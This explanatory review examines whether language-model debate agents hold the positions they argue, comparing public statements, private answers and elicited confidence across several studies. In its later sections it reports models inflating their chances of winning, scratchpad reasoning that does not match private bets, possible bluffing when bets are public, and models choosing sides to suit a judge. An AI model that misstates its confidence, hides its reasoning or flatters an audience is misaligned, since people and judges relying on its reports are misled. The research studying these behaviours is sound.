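# Do language model agents believe what they argue? Stated positions and elicited confidence in multi-agent systems

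## Stated positions, private answers and confidence reports

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is in a given text. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. A language model agent is a model working under standing instructions, called a prompt, which may include a task, a character to play or other agents to talk to. In multi-agent debate, several agents exchange arguments before they produce an answer or a judge decides. Engineers run these debates to get more accurate answers than one model gives alone, and AI safety researchers have proposed them as a way for a human judge to find out which of two sides is more truthful.

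Readers of a transcript can easily assume that an agent holds the answer it argued for. A researcher can test this assumption by asking the agent the same question where no other agent sees the reply. In this context, it is safest to use "belief" to mean a measured pattern of answers, without claiming anything about a mind.

### How a debate runs

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, describe a typical procedure. Each agent receives the question and a prompt and, before seeing the other agents' replies, writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score. The program that runs the debate joins these replies into one text, the shared history. In each later round, the agents take turns reading the question, their prompt and the history and writing a new reply, which the program adds to the history before the next agent's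 turn. After a preset number of rounds (three in their experiments, including the opening round), the program takes a majority vote or picks the answer with the highest confidence score. Other systems leave the decision to a moderator or to an agent that summarises the discussion.

Agents in that kind of debate start from their own answers. In other designs, each agent is assigned a position and must argue for it regardless of what it would answer if simply asked. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had pairs of models argue for and against policy motions in an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. In each round, debaters could read every speech from earlier rounds but not their opponent's speech from the current one, so neither had the advantage of replying second. AI judges gave verdicts on the debates between different models.

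What an agent says or votes where other agents, a judge or a user can see it is its stated position. A private answer comes from a separate call or channel that no other agent sees. Taking one is technically easy. In these set-ups an agent carries nothing from one call to the next except the text in its prompt, so a researcher can copy that text, add a question, record the reply and keep it out of the debate. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, do this after every round of a sixteen-round chat among ten agents, and the private call contains the agent's character description and the last five rounds of talk. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, ask for a confidential reply and a public one at each turn, under this rule:

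new history = old history + public utterance

The confidential reply never enters the history, so it cannot influence the other agent.

An agent's stated position and private answer can differ for several reasons. The most obvious is that the agent was assigned a side. Lin and Hooi tested a debate format that requires one agent to oppose the other's answer, and the opposing agent gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise have got right. A persona, meaning a character or social identity in the prompt, has a less direct effect. An agent in the role of a junior researcher isn't told which answer to give, but the role brings expectations about what such a person would defend and in front of whom. Social pressure comes from the other agents, who may outnumber the speaker or hold something it needs. In one of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' scenarios, two academics disagree over whether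 to submit a manuscript, and the prompt can add a past or future dependence that makes open disagreement risky for one of them, without instructing that agent to give way. If an agent instead finds the arguments in the history persuasive, its private answer should change along with its public one.

### Four ways to ask for a confidence

Elicited confidence is a probability or score that an agent gives, when asked, for an answer being right or for its side winning. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual techniques for estimating a model's confidence into reports, repeated sampling and token probabilities. Bets are a fourth technique.

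A confidence report is a number or phrase the agent writes to say how confident it is. For example, a researcher asks how confident the model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model writes "75%". Some prompts offer words in place of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose, without reasoning first, one of ten classes ranging from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

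Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text, such as an answer option, when it generates its reply. For a yes-or-no question the usual formula is

confidence in "yes" = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

where P(yes) adds up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "sure" and other affirmative wordings, and P(no) does the same for denials. If the affirmative wordings get 0.60 and the denials 0.20, the confidence is 0.75. Keeling and Street set out this formula in order to attack it. The missing 0.20 may sit on words such as "probably" or "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question, and the formula throws them away. For longer answers Lin and Hooi multiply the probabilities of the n tokens in the answer and take the nth root:

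confidence = [P(token 1) × … × P(token n)]^(1/n)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36, and the square root of that gives a confidence of 0.6. Without the root, long answers would score low just because they are long.

Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The researcher asks the same question N times in separate calls and counts the k replies that agree:

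confidence = k / N

If a model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 samples, its estimated confidence in that answer is 95%. If only 40 samples name him and the rest split 25 and 35 between two other directors, the estimate is 40%. The estimate also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens. At a low temperature, almost any model appears confident. Keeling and Street therefore recommend a temperature of 1 and a sampling method that excludes no tokens.

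A bet infers confidence from a choice. Say the agent gains r points if an event occurs and loses one point if it does not. At probability p the expected gain is p·r − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when

p > 1 / (r + 1)

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered models bets with r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which set the thresholds at 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A single choice shows only which side of a threshold the agent's confidence is on, but a series of choices narrows the range. For example, an agent that accepts at r = 4 and refuses at r = 2 has acted as if its confidence lay between 20% and 33.3%. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters also placed private "bets", from 0 to 100, but these were reports of how likely each debater thought it was to win.

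The methods do not agree well with one another. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared several of them on 100 trivia questions with two families of models. They scored each method by the probability that a correct answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. Confidence stated along with the answer scored 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement among three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. Sampling did worse partly because models repeat their mistakes. For four of one model's nine errors, all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. The exact figures deserve little weight because each model made only eight or nine errors. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with four model families stating higher confidence on invented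 answers than on correct ones and scoring between 0.28 and 0.36 on the same kind of scale. The questions and models differ, so both results may hold, but no one can assume that reported confidence tracks correctness without checking it on the model and material in use.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Because calibration is measured over many answers, a debater that gives itself a 70% chance and loses isn't necessarily miscalibrated. Debaters' confidence can also be checked without a verdict. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances, judged on the same transcript, should add up to about 100%. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters opened with an average of 73% each.

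Calibration alone is a weak standard. On a set of questions where half the answers are "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and quite useless. The Brier score is more demanding. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a version in which the forecaster earns money. Someone who reports the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If the forecaster's actual confidence is p, the expected payment is

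p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

Only the last term contains the report, and it is zero when x equals p, so a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting truthfully. A forecaster whose confidence is 35% expects about 77 cents for reporting 35% and 65 cents for reporting 70%. Under a simpler rule that pays x dollars if the event happens and 1 − x if it does not, the same forecaster would do best to report zero, since the expected payment rises steadily as x falls. A rule is called strictly proper if the truthful report is always the single best one.

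Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that such a rule can make a language model truthful, since a model cannot receive the money and there is no clear reason to think it would care about it. However, the wording of an offer does affect models' answers. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a bet, as a probability threshold and as a pair of error costs, all with the same break-even point. The strongest model they show switched its choice close to that point, while weaker ones often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. A capable model may therefore follow an offered payment well as an instruction, but the rule guarantees truthful reports only from an agent that is trying to maximise its score.

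### Measuring the gap

A public-private gap is a measured difference between an agent's stated position and its private answer or confidence. One way to express it is as a rate:

mismatch rate = turns in which the public and private answers differ / all turns compared

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues score each turn 1 if the agent's two answers fall on different sides of the question and 0 if they match, and then average. When both channels yield a probability for the same proposition, a signed difference holds more information:

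signed gap = public probability − private probability

A positive value means that the agent leans further towards the proposition in public than in private. The two measures can rank the same cases in opposite order. An agent at 51% in public and 49% in private counts as a full mismatch because it has switched sides, though the gap is only two points. Another at 95% and 55% has a gap of 40 points but doesn't count as a mismatch, since both figures are above 50%. Signed gaps also cancel in an average, so a group in which half the agents overstate and half understate may average zero and appear perfectly candid.

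Both measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same fixed answers, using equivalent wording, and the scores shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, with no audience involved. A public-private gap of five points could therefore come from rewording alone. The gap is also harder to measure in free conversation, because agents often don't state a definite position. Huang and colleagues label each public message as endorsing a claim, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it, so the size of the gap depends on whether hedging or ignoring the claim counts as differing from the private answer.

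In an invented example, two agents debate whether a bridge opened before 1900. One is assigned the side "yes" and argues for it. When asked privately, it puts the probability of "yes" at 35%. When asked for its chance of winning the debate, it answers 70%.

The stated position and the private answer differ, so the turn counts as a mismatch. If the agent told the judge that "yes" was 90% likely, the signed gap is +55 points. The distance between 70% and 35%, on the other hand, is no gap of either kind, because the two numbers concern different events. The opening date decides one and the judge decides the other. Suppose the agent expects to persuade the judge 96% of the time if the bridge did open before 1900 and 56% of the time if it did not, the opponent being a poor debater. Its overall chance of winning is then

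0.96 × 0.35 + 0.56 × 0.65 = 0.70

which is just what it reported. If the bridge turns out to date from 1912 and the judge votes "yes" all the same, both reports look rather good (squared errors of 0.12 and 0.09), even though the agent spent the whole debate arguing for a falsehood. The figures would clash only if the agent took the judge to be nearly infallible, since winning and being right would then be almost the same event. A high win estimate is for this reason poor evidence of what an agent would answer to the question under debate.

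### Compliance and private acceptance

Social psychologists found the same problem in people. Huang and colleagues take their terms from Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) and Herbert Kelman (1958). Compliance is public agreement without a change in the private answer, and private acceptance is a change in the private answer, whether or not the person voices it. In the research that Huang and colleagues draw on, majorities mostly produce compliance, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, while persistent minorities shift private judgment more than public behaviour. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also cite the economist Timur Kuran, who uses "preference falsification" to mean misstating what one wants to avoid social penalties for telling the truth.

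Distinguishing compliance from acceptance in agents requires at least three measurements: the private answer before the discussion, the stated position during it, and the private answer afterwards. If an agent privately answers "no" and then publicly sides with a group that says "yes", it has complied if its private answer is still "no" afterwards, and accepted if it is now "yes". An agent may also accept the group's answer without saying so, in which case the transcript shows hesitation even though the private answer has changed. A gap between the stated position and the private answer at the end of a discussion therefore doesn't by itself show which of the two the group changed. The difference matters in practice because a secret ballot would recover the agent's original answer only if the agent had complied.

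The agent in the bridge example fits neither term. It argued "yes" because it was prompted to, and no other agent had pressured it.

### Whether the reports are beliefs

Kuran's theory assumes that a person has a real preference to hide, and researchers disagree about whether language models have anything equivalent. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who call a model 75% confident usually mean it literally, because much of the research aims at honest models, and a model can report its confidence honestly only if it has some. A model without any might still produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and doubt that existing methods would detect them. A reported number is only one of several the model might have produced at random. Token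 probabilities apply to words rather than propositions, so "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" can yield a different figure from "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" They rate repeated sampling as the best of these methods, but they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect confidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for something inside a model to count as a belief, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that "Paris is in France" and its negation do not both come out as likely. It should be uniform, taking the same form across subjects. And the model should use it in producing its output. Their earlier work had already shown that accuracy alone is a poor guide. They re-examined a method for reading truth and falsity off a model's internal activity, and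 its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent using only its answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treat a model's stated probabilities as prices and compute the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a stock's return would fall in two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, when the sum is 0.7833. A trader who buys the parts and sells the whole gains about 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the stock does. Across fifteen models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of the responses, which may or may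 not match any "true" belief, and that a forecaster who is certain of something absurd can be perfectly coherent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats coherent confidence as a standard for judging models, without assuming that they meet it.

Smolin and Wilder turn the question into one about prediction. If it is useful to say that a model has a belief about a case, a single number for that case should predict its replies to many different requests. They put 16 requests about each of 500 cases to a range of models, in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they inferred one hidden number z between 0 and 1, and for yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

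log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z, with b above zero

so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For highly capable models the inferred number ranked held-out replies correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Asking for one probability in plain words captured over 90% of that predictive power in the best models, and much less in weak ones.

This is the best available reason to take a capable model's reported confidence seriously. Small incoherences like those Andrews and Sarkar found do not undo it, since a slightly inconsistent set of answers can still be highly predictable. But it leaves open Keeling and Street's question, which was about states that cause behaviour. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their tests also covered single decisions, in which no agent defended an assigned side or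 answered to a more powerful colleague.

It is also unclear whose belief it would be. The candidates include the base model, the model in a particular persona, and a single instance with the specific text in its context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then drew several probability reports from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the reports for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A debater's prompt also contains reasoning, much of it written by its opponent, so a private answer in the third round belongs to that instance at that point and may differ from the same model's answer in a fresh conversation.

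Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues make the most modest claim for the private channel. They do not treat it as privileged access to beliefs or intentions. A promise of confidentiality is part of the prompt, and it may well lead the model to produce the kind of text in which a character confides doubts. On this view, a private answer is written for a different audience and is no more authentic than the public one. Comparing the two is still useful. If the topic, role and history stay the same and only the announced audience changes, a gap larger than the ordinary variation between repeated answers is an effect of the audience, regardless of which answer is considered the agent's own.

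## Debaters asked for their chance of winning

A policy debate has no answer key, so researchers cannot mark the debaters' private answers right or wrong. Prasad and Nguyen instead asked each debater how likely it was to win. The two replies can be checked against each other because they should add up to 100%.

### Ten models in four conditions

The study, as revised in June 2025, used ten models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The six motions were policy proposals in the style of competitive debating, such as letting voters recall US state governors by petition. After each of its three speeches, a model bet on its chance of winning and explained the bet in a scratchpad that its opponent could not read.

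Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one condition, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. The first of these three had no other changes, in the second the debaters were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in the third each debater could see its opponent's bets.

| Condition | Mean opening bet | Mean closing bet | Both debaters' opening bets added | Both debaters' closing bets added |
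|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 146% | 167% |
| Self-debate | 64.1% | 75.2% | 128% | 150% |
| Self-debate, told the odds are even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 100% | 114% |
| Self-debate, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 127% | 148% |

The four conditions are the same size, so the overall mean should be the simple average of the four rows. For the opening bets, that is (72.9 + 64.1 + 50.0 + 63.5) / 4 = 62.6%. If the rows are correct, a different "grand overall" opening figure must be wrong. The overall mean isn't very informative, though, because it mixes debaters who had been told the odds with debaters who had not.

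### The zero-sum test

In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other side's loss. If p₁ and p₂ are the two debaters' actual chances of winning, p₁ + p₂ = 1. If they report c₁ and c₂, their combined overestimate is

(c₁ − p₁) + (c₂ − p₂) = c₁ + c₂ − 1

The two debaters' actual chances of winning add up to 100%, so we can calculate their average overconfidence without knowing either chance. Closing confidence averaged 83.3% across models, so the two reports add up to 166.6% on average. This exceeds 100% by 66.6 points, or 33.3 points per debater.

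The test works even with a bad judge. If the judge favoured long speeches or tossed a coin, exactly one debater would still win, so the two chances would still add up to 100%. A debater that understood the judge's habits would account for them in its bet.

However, the test gives only the average error. Suppose both debaters report 83% and one of them does have an 83% chance. That debater is right, and its opponent, whose chance is 17%, is wrong by 66 points. The test gives the same result when both chances are 50% and each debater is wrong by 33 points. Some very bad forecasts also pass. If one debater reports 90% and the other 10%, their reports add up to 100% as they should, even if the true chances are the reverse.

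Debaters overestimate their chances so much that, for many purposes, their bets are worse forecasts than a constant 50%. Half of all debaters win. A debater that always bet 83.3% and won half the time would have a Brier score of 0.36, while one that always bet 50% would have a better score of 0.25.

### When both sides expect to win

At the end of 37 of the 60 cross-model debates (61.7%), both debaters put their chance of winning at 75% or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this "a logical impossibility", which is a little too strong for any single debate. Each debater bets with different information, having just written a speech that the other hasn't read, so both could have sensible grounds for optimism.

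If the debaters were calibrated, both sides would put their chance of winning at 75% or more in at most 20 of the 60 debates, apart from luck. Debaters that confident should win at least three times for each loss. Sixty debates have only 60 winners, so at most 20 debaters that confident should lose, and every debate between two of them produces one such loser. Both sides were that confident in almost twice as many debates as this limit allows.

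The objection about different information doesn't apply to the averages in the table, for the same reason. A calibrated debater may bet too high in one debate and too low in the next, but over many debates its mean bet has to match its win rate. The two sides' win rates add up to 100%, so if both sides are calibrated, their mean bets must too.

### Differences between the models

All ten models were overconfident at the start of the cross-model debates. Their mean opening bets ranged from 65.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.1% for a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The three highest means belonged to this model, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, all of which were trained to reason at length before answering. Three models are too few to show that this training causes overconfidence, but extended reasoning evidently did not eliminate it.

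Opening confidence was less uniform when models debated copies of themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself a 43.3% chance of winning on average, so its two copies' estimates added up to less than 100%, and its individual estimates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's chat model started at about 56% and 55%, and most of the others started between 62% and 77%.

The mean opening bet was 72.9% in cross-model debates but 64.1% in self-debates. Debaters place this bet before reading anything by their opponent, so they cannot have noticed that the opponent argues as well as they do, and the difference presumably comes from the prompt. The prompt presumably also explains why debaters who were told that the odds were even had a mean opening bet of exactly 50.0%. Since a sentence in the prompt removed the average excess over 50% at the start of the debate, the opening bet looks less like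 a settled self-assessment and more like a default that the model gives when it lacks better information.

Even that 50.0% average is partly a coincidence, because the models' errors happened to cancel out. Only o3-mini bet 50% every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.3% and Qwen-Max 43.3%, while GPT-4o mini averaged 57.1% after being told that its chance was 50%. Each model's mean comes from about a dozen bets over the same six motions, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a second run. The overall excess, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

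All ten models date from 2024 and early 2025. A limited search found no study that repeated the experiment with models from 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Models have become more capable since then, but this may not have reduced their overconfidence, because the strongest of the ten were overconfident too.

### Why confidence rises

When its opponent makes a weak rebuttal, a debater should raise its estimate of its chance of winning, and the opponent should lower its own estimate if it judges its own work well. Anything that raises one side's chance lowers the other's by the same amount, so the average estimate over many debates should stay where it started. Prasad and Nguyen found instead that the average rose by 10 to 11 points in three of the conditions and by 7 points among debaters who had been told that the odds were even. That last group started with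 the correct average and became overconfident as they debated.

The timing of the bets could well inflate them. Each debater bets after writing its own speech and before reading the opponent's speech from the same round, so it has always seen one more speech from its own side than from the other. But this doesn't explain why the bets rise. The debater has seen one speech from its own side and none from the other at the opening bet, and three from its own side and two from the other at the closing bet. If the imbalance were driving the bets, confidence should be highest at the start and then fall.

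The content of the speeches is a more promising explanation. An opening speech makes a case, a rebuttal claims to find faults in the other side's case, and a final speech usually explains why the speaker has won. A model that has just written several paragraphs on why it has won must then write down its chance of winning, and a high number continues that text more naturally than a low one. If this explanation is right, the model is treating its own arguments as if they were evidence, and the effect should grow as its speeches shift from arguing about the motion to arguing about who won the debate.

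The experiment doesn't test this directly, but small changes to it would. A researcher could take the final bet before the model writes its final speech, or after it has read the opponent's. They could also give the finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model that argued for neither side and ask it for the same probability. If the fresh copy gives 50% and the debater gives 80%, the difference comes from having taken part in the debate. If the fresh copy also favours whichever side it is asked about, the wording of the question is causing the bias.

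### The comparison with human debaters

Human debaters also overrate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters, *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007), and report that the debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points. The models' average was higher in cross-model debates (72.9%) and about the same in self-debates (64.1%).

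The confidence of models and human debaters differs much more in spread than in mean. The models' opening bets in cross-model debates had a standard deviation of about 8 points, less than a quarter of the human figure. Human debaters must often have said that they would probably lose, or that they were almost sure to win, while the models nearly always gave figures between 60% and 85%. Debaters can be overconfident on average and still have a good sense of which rounds they can win, but the models' bets vary too little to reflect much of that sense.

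Meer and Van Wesep tested a theory that overconfidence persists because it helps people perform. If so, experience should make debaters' predictions more accurate but leave them overconfident, which is what they found. The model experiment has no equivalent result, because an agent that starts each debate from a fresh prompt gains no experience from earlier ones.

The two means are also not strictly comparable. The average chance of winning across all debaters in a contest should be 50%, but a sample of college debaters may include more good debaters than bad, and good debaters are right to expect to win more than half their rounds. The model sample avoids this problem because it includes both sides of every debate. The human mean may therefore overstate human overconfidence, and the gap in overconfidence between people and models could be wider than the difference between the two means.

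### Scratchpads and bets

After each speech, a debater privately bet a number and wrote its reasoning in a scratchpad. In the appendices to their paper, Prasad and Nguyen compare the two and count a mismatch where the confidence expressed in the reasoning differs from the bet. They present the mismatches as a reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer.

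Few of the scratchpads contain a number, which makes them hard to compare with the bets. Reasoning that arrives at 60% clearly does not match a bet of 75, but when there is no number, a human or automated reader has to judge how much confidence the prose expresses. For an invented scratchpad that reads "my evidence is stronger, although the point about cost hurts", one reader might say 60% and another 75%, and a bet of 75 would be a mismatch only for the first. Meyer and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence varies by several points when the request is merely reworded. The mismatch rate therefore depends heavily on where the reader draws the line, and it is best used to compare conditions that the same reader has judged in the same way.

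The opponent never sees the scratchpad and sees the bet only in the public-bet condition, so only there can a mismatch between the two be a gap between public and private confidence. Mismatches were also most common in that condition, which suggests that models bluff when their opponent can see the bet. But the mean opening bet was 63.5% when bets were public and 64.1% when they were private. If the models had generally been bluffing, the public figure should have been higher.

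The two findings are compatible, because the mean can stay the same while individual bets change. From private to public self-debates, the mean opening bet rose for six models, fell for three and did not change for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The largest rise was GPT-4o mini's, from 67.1% to 72.9%, and the largest fall was Gemini 2.0 Flash's, from 43.3% to 34.6%. Some models may raise their public bets to look strong while others lower theirs to look modest. Both would produce mismatches but cancel out in the average. With twelve bets per model, though, most of these shifts in the means are no larger than chance would produce.

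The reasoning may also have changed while the bets stayed the same. A debater who knows that the opponent will see its bet can now think about how the bet will look. If it uses the scratchpad to weigh the merits of the case and then to consider the impression a number will make, its reasoning is more likely to seem at odds with the number it bets. In that case, making bets public would increase the mismatches without making the bets less sincere. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the debater to state a probability in the scratchpad before every bet, so that they could subtract one from the other and see the direction of the difference.

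### Winning and being right

The bets clearly show that these models overrated their chances of winning, but they are much weaker evidence that the models believed what they argued. In the self-debates, the same model argued for and against a motion, and on average it bet 64% on each side. If the bets measured belief in the motion, the model would have thought the policy 64% likely to be right and 64% likely to be wrong. The bet depends on which side the prompt assigned. This could be because arguing a side makes the model favour it, because the model thinks well of its own speeches, or because it is playing the character of a competitor who expects to win.

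An experiment with human debaters shows how to measure these separately. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters estimated two probabilities. The first was that a fact helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, the fact was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone. The second was that the side proposing the motion would come first in at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which excluded the debater's own debate.

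When the debater's own room is left out, the answer reflects how strong they think the side's case is rather than how confident they are in their own speaking. To encourage honest answers, Schwardmann and colleagues paid the debaters in lottery tickets instead of cash, using a quadratic rule like the one behind the Brier score.

Before the organisers assigned sides, the two groups gave the same answers on the facts. After the 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the proposing side were about 7 percentage points more inclined than their opponents to believe the facts that suited that side. The gap in their forecasts of the other rooms' results was about 6 points. After an hour of debate, the gap on the facts had narrowed to about 5 points and the gap on the results had widened to about 8. Schwardmann and colleagues consider both changes small, and the changes may be noise, but belief in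 the facts and confidence in the side need not move together.

The zero-sum test can also be applied to the human result. If debaters on opposite sides differ by 6 points on the chance that the proposing side wins in other debates, their estimates for their own sides add up to roughly 106%. The college debaters put their chance of winning their own rounds at 65% on average, which corresponds to a total of 130%. These were different people in different competitions, so the two totals can't be compared precisely. But the contrast suggests that human debaters are overconfident mostly because they think highly of their own ability rather than their side.

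We don't know whether the same is true of models, because Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters only for their chance of winning, which mixes their view of their own performance with their view of the motion. After each speech, researchers could easily also ask a debater how often its side would win if other models argued it, and how likely some relevant fact is to be true. If the first estimate stayed near 50% while the debater's estimate of its own chance of winning rose to 80%, the rise would reflect its view of its own performance, not its view of the motion. A system that weights agents' answers by their confidence would then give more weight to agents that think they argue well.

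The payment for accuracy is harder to reproduce with language models, because a model cannot collect a prize. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros to test whether the debaters had been careless or insincere, and found no evidence that the larger prize reduced the bias in factual beliefs. Putting a larger prize in a model's prompt would test only how the model responds to the wording.

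## Beliefs measured before and after arguing a side

A debater's bet on winning is poor evidence of what it would answer if simply asked. A more direct method is to ask the model for its answer before assigning it a side, have it argue, and then ask again. Comparing the first answer with the speech shows whether the model argued for its own view, and comparing the two answers shows whether its answer changed.

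### Establishing a prior answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured the beliefs of GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The prompt required a clear stance in no more than 50 words.

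Carro and colleagues asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its stance, which left 145 questions.

The rule is strict because one failure by any of the four models removes a question, so losing more than half the questions doesn't necessarily mean that each model was very inconsistent. If the models failed independently, a failure rate of about 17% each would be enough, since 0.834⁴ is about 0.48. The same questions probably caused several models to fail at once, in which case each model's failure rate was higher than 17%.

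To measure consistency, the researchers put each question to each model six times and calculated the entropy of the replies:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of replies that take each of the two stances, and p₃ is the share that take neither. A share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. Six identical replies give an entropy of 0, and an even three-way split gives log 3, or about 1.10. The mean entropy was 0.0106 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.0119 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.0124 for GPT-4o and 0.0207 for o3.

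GPT-4o's highest entropy on any question was 0.4506, which means five of the six replies agreed and one differed. Its mean therefore implies four such questions among the 145, with six identical replies on each of the other 141. The highest entropy for o3 was 1.0114, which means the replies split three, two and one.

The count matches 145 questions, not 300, so the entropies evidently cover only questions that had already passed the rewording test. The models were steady on these questions but would probably be less so on moral questions in general. Carro and colleagues call their way of measuring beliefs relatively weak. With no correct answers to check against, it can establish only that a model keeps giving the same reply.

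### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose which stance to defend. The prompt set the goal of convincing the judge and described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's prior. For example, a model that had put duty before retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. Models were given the same choice before consultancies, in which one model, with no opponent, tries to persuade a judge who asks it questions.

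All four models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. The difference was statistically significant in both debates and consultancies (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancies, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, used to persuade. The model's view need not change, because picking the side the judge already favours is good tactics for an agent told to win. A freely chosen side is therefore decent evidence of a model's prior answer only when the model knows nothing about its audience.

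The debaters wrote their speeches for the fictional judge in their prompt, but Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates. It had instructions to be objective and played no character.

### Persuasive speeches and good arguments

Each debater spoke three times, in about 200 words a turn. In the simultaneous format, neither debater could see the other's current speech, every pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge read the speeches in both orders. In the sequential format, the second speaker could reply to the first within the same round, which was a large advantage. Each pair of models held 290 debates, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than the roughly 145 expected by chance.

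Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. The 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash implies an expected win rate of 76% for o3 in their debates, and it won 80%. Each model also received two separate ratings, one for arguing in line with its prior belief and one for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings and won more consultancies when they argued in line with their prior beliefs.

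A separate test of the arguments gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for that model's prior and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often picked the argument against the prior as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). When asked which argument attacked the opponent less, it chose the one against the prior 46.38% of the time, so it judged arguments for the prior to be slightly gentler overall.

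Carro and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible because lying takes people effort and tends to produce longer, more elaborate stories, which can be mistaken for quality. They add that this may not apply to language models. A simpler explanation is that the two sides require different arguments. The case against inventing certifications needs only two sentences, while a case for it needs context, examples and careful argument. The extra material could earn higher scores for clarity and evidence without convincing the judge.

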